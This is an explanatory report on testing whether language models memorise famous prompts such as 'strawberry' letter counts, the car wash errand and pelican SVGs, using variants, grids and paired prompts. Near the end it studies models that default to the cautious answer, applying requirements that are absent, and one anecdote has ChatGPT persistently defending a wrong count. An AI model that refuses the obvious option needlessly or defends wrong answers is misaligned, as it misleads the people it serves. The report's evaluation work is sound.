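Smith concluded that the labellers had intervened. He thought GPT-3's answer to a slightly different question confirmed this. On 19 March, GPT-3 still replied that there was no definitive answer when asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire.

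Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, repeated the story on his blog under a headline about an army of humans fixing GPT-3's bad answers. Several readers objected, including a co-author of the original GPT-3 paper. Katyanna Quach, a reporter at The Register, asked OpenAI about it, and a spokesperson told her, "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers." Smith wrote that he had been mistaken, and Gelman changed the headline and added a postscript. But Smith was still puzzled, because the answers had differed between the two days even though they never varied when he repeated questions within a day.

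In Mind Matters' *Soylent AI is…people!* (2022), another writer asked GPT-3 whether AI or humans were answering his questions. The reply was that humans were, and further replies described a team of people who picked from prewritten responses. He believed this, but the replies are very poor evidence, because a language model produces a plausible continuation of the conversation and cannot check OpenAI's staffing. The same transcript also contains the reply "No, the model is not human" and a statement that earlier answers were lies.

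A more useful test came from a forum user who repeated the grape juice question many times. The model gave Smith's answer of 19 March word for word every time, even at the highest temperature. The user then changed the question:

| Question | Reply |
|---|---|
| Does grape juice taste better with sour milk? | No |
| Does grape juice taste better with sour cream? | No |
| Does wine taste better with sour cream? | No definitive answer, a matter of taste |
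| Should I add sour milk to grape juice to improve it? | Not necessary, but it could make a refreshing drink |

The user took this as a sign that someone had supplied the right answer to the original question and that the model hadn't learned anything more general. It does look like a stored answer, because the model gives the same reply to the original wording every time, still gives it after a small change, and fails when the prompt changes a little more.

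Three explanations were better than staff typing in replies. Readers of Gelman's blog mostly suggested random sampling. One of them repeated Smith's fire-lighting question and got seven different replies, several of which allowed for a bat. Sampling explains the four answers about the stairs in January well, but it explains the March results poorly. If each reply had been a coin toss between evasive and direct, the chance of getting evasive replies to all five questions in the table on the first day and direct replies on the second would be 1 in 1,024. Smith probably reported his most striking cases, so that figure overstates the case against sampling, but he had also repeated some of the questions.

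The second explanation is a new default model. OpenAI had already made one such switch since Smith's first test. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced on 27 January that the InstructGPT models were now the default. Then a new version, text-davinci-002, came out on 15 March, according to *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*. One of Gelman's readers put Smith's questions to the new version and its predecessor at temperature 0. The predecessor hedged, much as GPT-3 had on 18 March, and the new version gave direct answers like those of 19 March. A new default would explain why so many answers changed at once and in the same direction.

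The change came three days after the release. OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* describes the company as "rolling out" the new versions, so Smith's account may have switched late. Or he may have selected a different model without noticing. His article doesn't give a model version or a temperature, so nobody could check. By April, text-davinci-002 was the default for the second Mind Matters writer.

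The third explanation is fine-tuning on Smith's questions, and he was close to right. OpenAI publicly described how its labellers wrote example answers to prompts submitted by customers, and how it then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. His January questions could have reached the training data that way. But he first asked about campfires and grape juice on 18 March, three days after OpenAI released text-davinci-002. If he was using that version on the 19th, OpenAI can't have trained it on those questions, unless it replaced the model overnight and kept the name. The questions probably weren't in the pretraining text either, since OpenAI said the newest of that text dated from June 2021.

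A new default model is therefore the best explanation, though nobody can prove it because the records are missing. This means the grape juice answer probably wasn't stored, even though it looked exactly like a stored one. The forum user couldn't tell because they had nothing to compare it with. A few equally silly questions that nobody had published would have been the obvious comparison. If the model had been just as rigid about those, its rigidity about grape juice would not have been evidence that the answer was stored.

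### Why tuned models repeat themselves

*Mysteries of mode collapse* makes roughly that comparison, for other reasons, using text-davinci-002. Given the prompt "Are bugs real?", the model replied in almost the same words each time that there is no one answer to this question and that it is up to the individual to decide. It gave most of the words in the reply a very high probability, often above 99%. "Are AIs real?" produced nearly the same reply. The original GPT-3, without text-davinci-002's tuning, gave a wide range of replies to the bug question.

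Raising the temperature didn't help much. If a word has a 99% chance and the only alternative has 1%, the model still picks the first word about 96% of the time at a temperature of 1.4. The replies hardly changed at that setting. At 1.9, they soon turned into nonsense because thousands of very unlikely words had each become a little more likely, but the model wrote the same reply up to the first nonsensical word. The author also edited replies halfway through and let the model continue. After most edits, the model wrote a sentence or two that fit the new text, then returned to nearly the same ending.

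The author first thought that the tuning data must contain many tactful replies to controversial questions and that the model was applying them too widely, which this report would call a default answer. But such examples could hardly explain why the model also strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Small changes to the prompt usually left its favourite the same, while a completely different prompt often produced a new one. The untuned model's choices were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. A tester who knew only that the model kept saying 97 might well suspect that it had memorised the answer.

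The author originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model scores replies by predicting how people would rank them. The essay now opens with a correction, because several well-placed sources told the author that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 this way. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI fine-tuned it on answers written by people and on highly rated answers from models. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning, and *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that it generally didn't show the same collapse. The author's observations still stand, but ordinary fine-tuning can evidently cause the collapse too.

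Some of this consistency is intentional. If a model assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true, a user would rather hear "probably" every time than "yes" in four chats out of five. Tuning a model to answer consistently can also make it more consistent on questions outside the tuning data.

Newer models behave in much the same way. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories that models wrote before and after tuning, all beginning "Once upon a time". Tuning made the stories much more alike, and in most comparisons the larger tuned models varied less than the smaller ones. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) argues that tuning teaches a model a small stock of templates for good replies. When the researchers barred words that these templates depend on, the replies of three tuned models became 17% to 48% worse. The untuned versions changed far less, and one improved.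 An answer can therefore be very stable under one exact set of conditions but easily disrupted by a slight change to them.

The most detailed evidence comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion weights whose developer released a copy from every stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and calculated how many really different answers these amounted to, on a scale from 1 (all identical) to 16 (nothing in common). The average fell from about 3.4 before tuning to about 1.8 after it. On school mathematics problems it fell to 1.3.

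They also checked whether the test prompts were in the tuning data. Nine of the 15 sets had almost no overlap with it, and the collapse was just as visible in those sets. So a model can become very repetitive on prompts its developer never used for tuning. The check didn't cover the pretraining text, but the untuned model had learned from the same text and gave more varied answers.

The choice of training examples seemed to matter as much as the training method. One branch of the model learned from worked solutions written by only two other models, and it lost 62% of its variety in that stage. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. Turning off the model's written reasoning didn't restore the lost variety, and it made the model less accurate. The answers often still varied in wording but not in meaning, so a tester should compare what they recommend and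 ignore the phrasing.

Part of the variety was lost because the model stopped giving wrong answers. Before tuning, it solved 56% of the school mathematics problems on a single attempt and at least 94% within 16 attempts. After tuning on the worked solutions and the later training stages, it solved 93% on a single attempt. So for most of these problems, the model went from sometimes being right to nearly always being right, and almost none of the problems were in the tuning data. GPT-5's score on the car wash prompt could rise from seven out of ten to ten out of ten in the same way.

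## Reword the prompt and vary its details

A tester can look for a stored answer by comparing the famous prompt with variants, meaning changed versions that need the same reasoning. A model with a stored answer to the car wash question should do better on it than on obscure questions that are just as hard. A model that works out what an errand requires should do about equally well on both. The quantity to estimate is

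$$B = s_{\text{famous}} - \bar{s}_{\text{variants}}$$

where the first term is the success rate on the famous prompt and the second is the average success rate on its variants. If *B* is clearly above zero, training on the famous prompt is probably helping. If it is near zero, the model's success extends to the variants, whatever produced it. This only works if the variants really are equally hard, and often they aren't.

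### What to change

The smallest change is a paraphrase, such as "My car is filthy and there's a car wash 50 metres from here. Do I go on foot or take the car?" This can detect an answer that depends on the exact wording. For example, a commenter on Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024) reported that ChatGPT counted the r's correctly when asked "How many instances of the letter R are there in the word 'strawberry'?" but answered "two" to "How many Rs are in strawberry?" A model that passes this test may still be using a stored answer.

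Next, the tester can change names and numbers. The car wash could be 80 metres away, or a friend could be asking. These changes detect an answer that depends on the original details. But they can also make the question easier by accident. If the car wash were five kilometres away, a model would recommend driving even if it didn't take into account that the car has to be there.

Two tests from 2024 applied these ideas to school mathematics. Researchers at Scale AI created GSM1k by writing about a thousand new problems to match a popular test called GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models' scores barely dropped. Researchers at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. School arithmetic is now too easy for either test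 to reveal much about the strongest models.

A bigger change is to replace the car wash with another errand that requires the car, such as getting new tyres or a vehicle inspection. A model that has only learned a fact about car washes may fail, while one that checks what has to be present should succeed. The right answer is still "drive", so a model that says "drive" by default will also pass.

The most thorough design is a grid, in which a tester combines, say, five vehicles with six services and asks the model about all thirty pairs. Some vehicles and services will be harder than others, and the results show by how much. The tester can then check whether the model does better on the famous pair than its results for that vehicle and that service elsewhere in the grid predict.

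### The r's in "strawberry"

The best-known case of swapping one detail began with counting the r's in "strawberry". Models receive tokens instead of letters, and GPT-4 splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the r's, a model must have learned how each token is spelled.

In 2024, many models said that "strawberry" has two r's. On OpenAI's forum, someone replied to the bug report *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"* that both GPT-4 and GPT-4o got the count wrong. Another user asked ChatGPT to write and run a program that counted the r's in "strrawberries", and it correctly reported four. By late August, the mistake was famous enough that Language Log collected examples in *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024).

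By December, ChatGPT got "strawberry" right. Mark Liberman, a linguist who writes for Language Log, then asked it for the number of e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence, and it answered 56 instead of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 2 showed the same pattern in Language Log's *AI counting again* (2024). These errors don't show that the models had stored the answer for "strawberry", because the second question was much harder. The sentence has 71 words, and a model that counted each word correctly 99% of the time would get all of them right only about half the time. Liberman also noticed that ChatGPT now seemed to count any letter in a single word correctly.

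The next famous failure allowed a fairer comparison. On 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, the sociologist Kieran Healy asked it how many b's are in "blueberry". It answered three and kept defending that answer in the conversation he posted (Healy, 2025). One of his students tried the question and got the correct answer, two.

Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2025), asked ten models 100 times each how many r's are in "strawberry", and all but Gemini 2.5 Flash were right every time. Then he asked about the b's in "blueberry" 274 times. GPT-5 Chat, the version without a separate reasoning stage, was often wrong, while most of the others still had perfect scores. Woolf suspected that developers had trained their models on the strawberry question. This comparison provides some evidence of that for GPT-5 Chat, but none for the models that were also perfect on "blueberry".

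Difficulty does not easily explain the gap in GPT-5 Chat's results. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven older models on letter counting across a large sample of words. The models made more errors when words were longer or the correct count was higher, while the number of tokens mattered little. "Blueberry" is shorter than "strawberry" and has a lower count, so it should have been slightly easier. Perhaps GPT-5 Chat had learned "three" as the answer for "strawberry" and that answer had spread to a similar question, much as the word "vermilion" did in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

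On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that it could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users replied with "cranberry", which also has three. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many 'R's are in 'strawberry'* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly found only one, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports getting two from GPT-5.5. These mistakes don't fit the idea that "three" had spread from "strawberry" to other berries, because ChatGPT would then have been right about "cranberry" by accident. Both outlets raised the possibility that programmers had hard-coded an answer to the "strawberry" question. Ordinary training on the famous prompt could have the same effect.

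These were only a few trials. The announcement had also claimed success on the car wash prompt, and the two outlets disagreed about whether that was true on the day. Dataconomy (2025) had reported in December that GPT-5.2 still counted two r's in "strawberry", months after GPT-5 Chat had got it right 100 times in a row. In July 2026, OpenAI's new voice model counted two e's in "seventeen", which has four, according to *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026). In September, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) described another viral video of ChatGPT miscounting e's. People share such videos because the model fails, so the videos can't show how often it fails.

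The same problem affects some of the academic evidence. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) write that leading models answered the strawberry question correctly in November 2025, but that slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r, could still cause errors. They describe their screenshots as a selection from a few attempts to make the models fail. If a model gets each variant right 90% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one failure 65% of the time, even if the model does no better on the original question.

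Their own experiment shows how testing a model only on "strawberry" can lead to the opposite mistake of badly overestimating it. They trained a small model whose input included the spelling of each token. It correctly answered "3" for "strawberry" but scored only 27.4% on a test of 2,450 letter-counting questions.

### Recent models and made-up words

A made-up word is unlikely to have a stored answer. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, used three of them to check that a reasoning setting worked. They asked six models how many r's are in "raspberry", how many w's are in "waspbewwy", how many s's are in "laspbelly" and how many b's are in "baspbebbby". Each model answered each question 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it on. These are the numbers of correct answers with it off:

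| Model | raspberry | waspbewwy | laspbelly | baspbebbby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95 | 0 | 99 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 9 | 5 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 98 | 9 | 63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Testing GPT-5.4 on only one made-up word could have led to opposite conclusions, depending on the word. In the first two columns, its score falls from 95 for "raspberry" to 0 for "waspbewwy", which has a w in place of each r and so the same correct count. On its own, that drop looks like clear evidence that the model had memorised the answer for "raspberry". But the model did very well on the other two made-up words, and a test using only "laspbelly" would have suggested that it could count.

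More runs of the same word wouldn't have helped. With *K* variants and *n* runs of each, the squared standard error of the average success rate is roughly

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}$$

where τ² measures how much the true success rate differs between variants and σ² how much the result differs between runs of one variant. Extra runs shrink only the second term. GPT-5.4 averaged 63% on the three made-up words. If all 300 answers were independent, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points. Because the words differ so much, it is really about 32. Thirty made-up words asked ten times each would have cost the same and been far more informative.

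With reasoning on, five of the six models were right every time. The sixth, GPT-5.4-mini, got "waspbewwy" right 81 times and "baspbebbby" 99 times. So these models could count letters in unfamiliar words, but some often didn't when they had to answer immediately. Even with reasoning off, the Claude models usually spelled the word out in their visible replies, while GPT-5.4 did so in only 5% of replies. Comparing models with reasoning off may therefore partly measure how much each one writes before answering.

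### Fair variants

Unfamiliar words can be easier for a model than familiar ones. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) compared English words with random strings on tasks such as measuring length and recognising palindromes. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. They attribute most of these to tokens. A token covered about 3.2 characters of an English word but only 1.9 of a random string, so the model had more direct access to the random string's letters. A model that does equally well on "strawberry" and a random string may therefore still be relying on a stored answer to make up for the English word being harder.

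A set of variants can also contain clues to the answers. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a letter-counting test. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so longer words tended to have higher counts. The letter in the question alone predicted the count with a score of 0.46, and the number of repeated letters in the word predicted it with a score of 0.59. The researchers rebuilt the test using words with exactly two repeated letters and chose the letter in the question more evenly.

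The right answers should vary too. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to most letter-counting questions, whatever the word, so they would have done very well on a set of variants whose right answer was always 1.

Variants also become less useful once they are well known. "Blueberry" and "cranberry" became famous too, so newer models may have trained on them. Even a made-up word can end up in the training data. Artificial Analysis' *Strawrbrerrry eval* is a public page that asks for the number of r's in that word and gives the expected answer, six. A tester should write new variants, record when they wrote them, and keep them private until the test is over.

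Even with perfect variants, a *B* of zero doesn't show that the developer didn't train the model on the task. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 7,790 words, each with its number of r's. On 7,790 other words, its failure rate for r's fell from 15.25% to 0.74%. Swapping "strawberry" for other words would not have revealed this training. Swapping the letter would have given some evidence of it, because the failure rate for a's barely moved, from 13.0% to 12.6%, although the rate for m's fell from 11.8% to 1.6%.

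### The pelican on a bicycle

The clearest example of a full grid uses a drawing prompt. For several years, the programmer Simon Willison has asked new models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, so a language model can produce one. The results became so popular that people wondered whether AI companies were training their models for this prompt.

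Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a company that trained a model for this prompt would get caught. If a model suddenly produced an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask for other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse drawings would reveal the training. He also noted that even the best pelicans still looked awful, and quoted a denial from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI.

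In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (July 2026), Castillo ran the test systematically, combining eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models from seven companies drew each of the 48 combinations three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the scene from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

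Pelicans on bicycles came 42nd out of the 48 combinations. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. A pelican on a bicycle may be hard to draw, so the low ranking doesn't rule out special training. The judge found a missing or disconnected part on two-thirds of the bicycles.

Castillo therefore used a regression to adjust for difficulty. In symbols, the score of a drawing by lab *l* of animal *a* on vehicle *v* is

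$$\text{score} = \alpha_l + \delta_{av} + \beta_l\,[\text{pelican}] + \gamma_l\,[\text{bicycle}] + \kappa_l\,[\text{pelican and bicycle}] + \text{error}$$

Each square bracket equals 1 when the drawing fits the description and 0 otherwise. The first term measures how well the lab's model draws in general, and δ is how easy that combination is for all the models. β and γ are the lab's extra skill with pelicans and with bicycles, compared with the average lab. κ is the lab's remaining advantage on the famous combination. A lab that trained on Willison's prompt might have a high κ, or high β and γ if the training also improved its other pelicans and bicycles.

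None of the seven estimates of κ was statistically significant. The largest was +0.35 points for GLM-5.2, with a p-value of 0.12, so noise alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 12% of the time. The pelican effects were all between −0.11 and +0.14. The only significant result was Gemini 3.5 Flash's advantage of 0.27 points on bicycles, with a p-value of 0.022. But the study included 21 such tests. If no lab had any real advantage and the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant 66% of the time. The Gemini result is not significant after the usual Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests and so lowers it to about 0.002.

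The study could easily have missed a modest boost. Its intervals averaged about ±0.6 points, so a real boost of 0.6 points would come out significant only about half the time. Halving the intervals would take roughly four times as many drawings, which would be affordable, since the whole experiment cost about $80.

Some people had suspected memorisation because the pelicans always seemed to face right. All 21 pelicans on bicycles did, and no other combination was unanimous. However, 78% of all the pelicans faced right, as did 81% of all the animals on bicycles, compared with 60% of the drawings overall. If the two tendencies add up on the log-odds scale, about 91% of pelicans on bicycles should face right, and there is about a 14% chance that all 21 would. With 48 combinations, one unanimous result isn't surprising. Pelicans on scooters and antelopes on scooters were each one drawing short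 of unanimous.

"Plane" was a poor choice of vehicle because models often read it as a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it, so those scores partly measure how the model understood the word. Castillo also relied on a single judge and didn't check whether it would give the same drawing the same score twice. Any general bias the judge had towards one lab's style would cancel out, because the regression compares each lab's drawings with others from the same lab.

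A more serious problem is that the grid can't detect broader training. If a lab trained its model on thousands of SVGs of animals on vehicles, all 48 scores would rise together, and the model would just look good at drawing. Castillo acknowledges this and says that Google openly works on SVG drawing in general. He considers broader training more plausible than training on pelicans alone.

He also doesn't mention that the regression can't detect training on the famous prompt if all seven labs did it to the same extent. It compares each lab with the average lab, so δ would absorb the improvement and every κ would be zero. The low rank of the pelican on a bicycle is some evidence against a large shared boost, but we can't say how low it should rank without knowing how hard the combination is.

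Willison (2026) praised the study and said his own checks had only been random spot checks. His argument that labs would get caught holds when the training is narrow and effective. A lab that trained on a wide range of drawings, or gained only half a point, could probably avoid being caught.

### Chess positions at increasing distance

A tester can rank prompts by how far they are from anything in the training data, rather than sorting them into famous and unfamiliar. This is difficult for questions about car washes but easier for chess, where databases record which positions people have played. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) created three sets of 500 positions. The "known" positions each appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the "nearby" set, they played 20 random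 legal moves from the start, ten by each side, and kept positions that weren't in the database. For the "remote" set, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board.

Each model had to suggest the best move. A chess engine then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, up to a limit of 1,000. Illegal moves counted as 1,000. These are the results for two recent models at their lowest reasoning settings:

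| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| Nearby | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Remote | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

Both models got steadily worse as the positions became less familiar, but unfamiliar positions may also be harder to play well. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program that learned by playing itself, lost an average of 4 points in its best category and 54 in its worst. Pleiss and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate novelty from difficulty in their results on move quality.

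They put more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. A model that had fully learned how a bishop moves shouldn't need to have seen the position before. This is a good argument, although a scattered board could still make the rules harder to check, for instance if the king is already in check. The study also counted answers that weren't in valid chess notation as illegal, and these made up 14.4% of Claude's answers across the three sets.

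When Pleiss and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate, its average loss fell by 77% in known positions and by 65% in remote ones. Because the relative gain was smaller in remote positions and took more tokens, they suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model make better use of what it has memorised. But the absolute gain was much larger in remote positions, where the average loss fell from about 850 to 300, compared with about 51 to 12 in known ones. A model that only retrieved familiar moves would be unlikely to improve so much on boards that nobody had ever played.

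The study didn't test Gemini or Claude at higher reasoning settings, so the table probably understates what they can do. For a fairer comparison, Pleiss and colleagues propose comparing familiar positions with rare ones that could arise in a real game, matched for the pieces left and the number of legal moves.

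## Change the problem so that the familiar answer is wrong

A tester has to change the errand so that "walk" becomes the right answer. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the model says "drive" by default or works out its answer from where the car has to be.

### How a paired test works

A paired test uses two almost identical prompts whose right answers differ. In the first, there is an unstated reason for the less obvious choice, such as the car having to be at the car wash. In the second, a small edit removes that reason, for instance by making the errand a gift card. The tester runs both prompts many times and counts how often the model says "drive". Li and colleagues write *p*_A for the probability of that choice when the reason is present and *p*_R for its probability when the reason is absent. Selectivity is the difference:

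$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0. A model that always says "walk" or answers at random also gets 0. Only a model whose answer changes with the errand can get close to 1.

Li and colleagues ran 100 such pairs, covering many kinds of everyday decision, on GPT-5.4. It made the choice that the hidden reason calls for in 92% of runs when the reason was present and in 31% when it was absent, so *S* = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The 92% alone overstates how well the model handles these questions, because its usual answer changed correctly in only 63 of the 100 pairs. In 29 it made the cautious choice both times, and in 8 it missed the reason and chose the obvious option both times.

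### Changing the distance as well as the errand

Before writing those pairs, Li and colleagues studied the car wash question in seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They asked the models whether to walk or drive to a car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and then to a coffee shop at the same distances. Driving is always the right answer for the car wash, but for the coffee shop it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

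If the errand settled the matter, the log-odds of "drive" at the car wash would be high at every distance, and the curve would be flat. None of the models behaved like that. In all seven, the preference for driving rose with distance in both cases, and the car wash curve was roughly the coffee curve moved up by a constant:

$$\ell_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx \ell_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The log-odds below are for an immediate answer, without written reasoning, and negative values favour "walk".

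| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift δ | "Drive" first wins at the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −26.7 | −12.8 | 10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | −13.8 | −5.0 | 4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | −17.8 | −11.8 | 7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | −8.4 | −4.9 | 2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.1 | −2.4 | 2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −4.6 | −2.7 | 2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.9 | +2.1 | 2.5 | 10 m |

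GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to answer "drive" at the 100 metres of the test question, but the errand didn't have an unusually large effect on it. At 10 metres, changing the errand from coffee to a car wash multiplied its odds of "drive" by about 20. The same change multiplied Qwen3-4B's odds by about a million, but Qwen3-4B still answered "walk" because its odds of "drive" were so low for coffee. GPT-OSS-120B had only a weak preference for walking to get coffee. By these figures, it would recommend the car about 29% of the time for a coffee 10 metres away.

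Li and colleagues conclude that the errand has only a small effect on the decision in all seven models, including the one that answered correctly. I think this slightly understates the effect on GPT-OSS-120B, whose more likely answer changed from "walk" to "drive" when the errand changed. A model that favours driving more as the distance grows isn't necessarily making a mistake either, since a distant car wash is a long walk and the car still has to be there.

 

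A question about replacing a flat tyre gives stronger evidence. The shift was only 0.5, and GPT-OSS-120B leaned towards "walk" at 10 metres, so its right answer to the car wash question didn't carry over reliably to a very similar problem.

### From 500 prompts to 100 pairs

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote a test of 500 prompts and ran it ten times on each of 14 models. The models averaged 84.2% when a hidden requirement applied. They did worst when an object had to be present at the destination, as at the car wash, averaging 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for other requirements, such as the shop having to offer the service. On 19 scenarios written with three strengths of misleading detail, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the detail became weaker.

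The test also included versions with the requirement removed, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on those. The two versions often differed in more than the requirement, so this result does not establish that the models default to the cautious answer. Their lengths differed by ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 pairs the researchers checked were close enough to count as minimal pairs.

So they built 100 better scenarios, each with two versions. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" is enough to reverse the sensible choice. Five people rated each version, and a scenario was kept only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each version. Two more people checked that only the intended detail differed between versions. They rejected 41 of the 141 candidates. The gift card scenario seems to have been one of these, since its label in the 500-prompt test, A1-001, is on the list of scenarios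 that failed even after a rewrite. A tester who wants to use the gift card question should try it on a few people first.

Ten models then answered each prompt seven times, choosing between two labelled options. The last column covers only the scenarios where an object has to be present.

| Model | Reason present (*p*_A) | Reason absent (*p*_R) | Selectivity | Reason present, object must be there |
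|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
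| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so a test made up only of ordinary questions would put it first. It came fourth because selectivity also counts the opposite mistake:

$$S = 1 - (1 - p_A) - p_R$$

The first subtraction is for missing real requirements, and the second is for applying absent ones. Claude lost nothing on the first and 0.184 on the second. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 0.007 and 0.117, so it scored higher. The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap, with Claude's running from 0.74 to 0.89 and DeepSeek's from 0.82 to 0.92. But all ten models applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones, and the difference was statistically significant for each model.

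The human score of 0.867 is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher.

GPT-OSS-120B, the model that had answered "drive" to the car wash question, was right in only 48% of runs on questions where an object had to be present. The format was different, so the comparison isn't exact, but its success on the famous question was clearly a poor predictor of success on similar ones. When the errand was getting new tyres fitted across the street, models said "drive" 46% of the time on average.

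The researchers fixed the wording of the pairs before running any model on them, so stored answers to these exact prompts can't explain the cautious choices. A general default to the cautious answer is more likely. Some caution may be sensible, because driving when you could have walked is a much smaller mistake than arriving without the car. If the second mistake is ten times as bad, driving is the better choice whenever there is more than about a 9% chance that the car is needed. That might justify caution in a doubtful case, but the raters had found these cases fairly clear.

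### Fixes that may only change the default

The same ambiguity affects attempts to fix the problem with a better prompt. Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car wash question under six conditions, with 20 runs each:

| System prompt | "Drive" in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Role and reasoning steps | 17 |
| Role, reasoning steps and facts | 19 |
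| All of these and some background notes | 20 |

One of the facts was that the car was parked in the driveway, and the model still mostly failed when given them. The reasoning steps helped far more. But "drive" was the right answer in every condition, and Jo didn't test an errand for which driving would be wrong. The steps may have made the model consider what the errand required, or may have made it more inclined to recommend driving in general.

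In the 17 correct replies, the tasks that Claude wrote down were all about getting the car there, which favours the first explanation. The evidence is less clear in Jo's follow-up with the long interview-coaching prompt. For the second job candidate, Jo's search patterns found a mention that the car had to be there in only two of the six replies that recommended driving. In another five runs, the reply mentioned this but did not recommend driving.

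Li and colleagues tested prompts of this kind on pairs. One such prompt told the model to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. On the 500-prompt test, this raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%, but on the 100 pairs, the model's selectivity fell by 0.04. The two tests also differ in format and scoring, so pairing may not fully explain the difference in results.

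Another prompt told the model to imagine that the main object or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy hardly changed when the requirement was present, but the model applied absent requirements 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. A tester who used only ordinary questions would have concluded the prompt was harmless. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model in the main analysis improved selectivity significantly, by 0.04.

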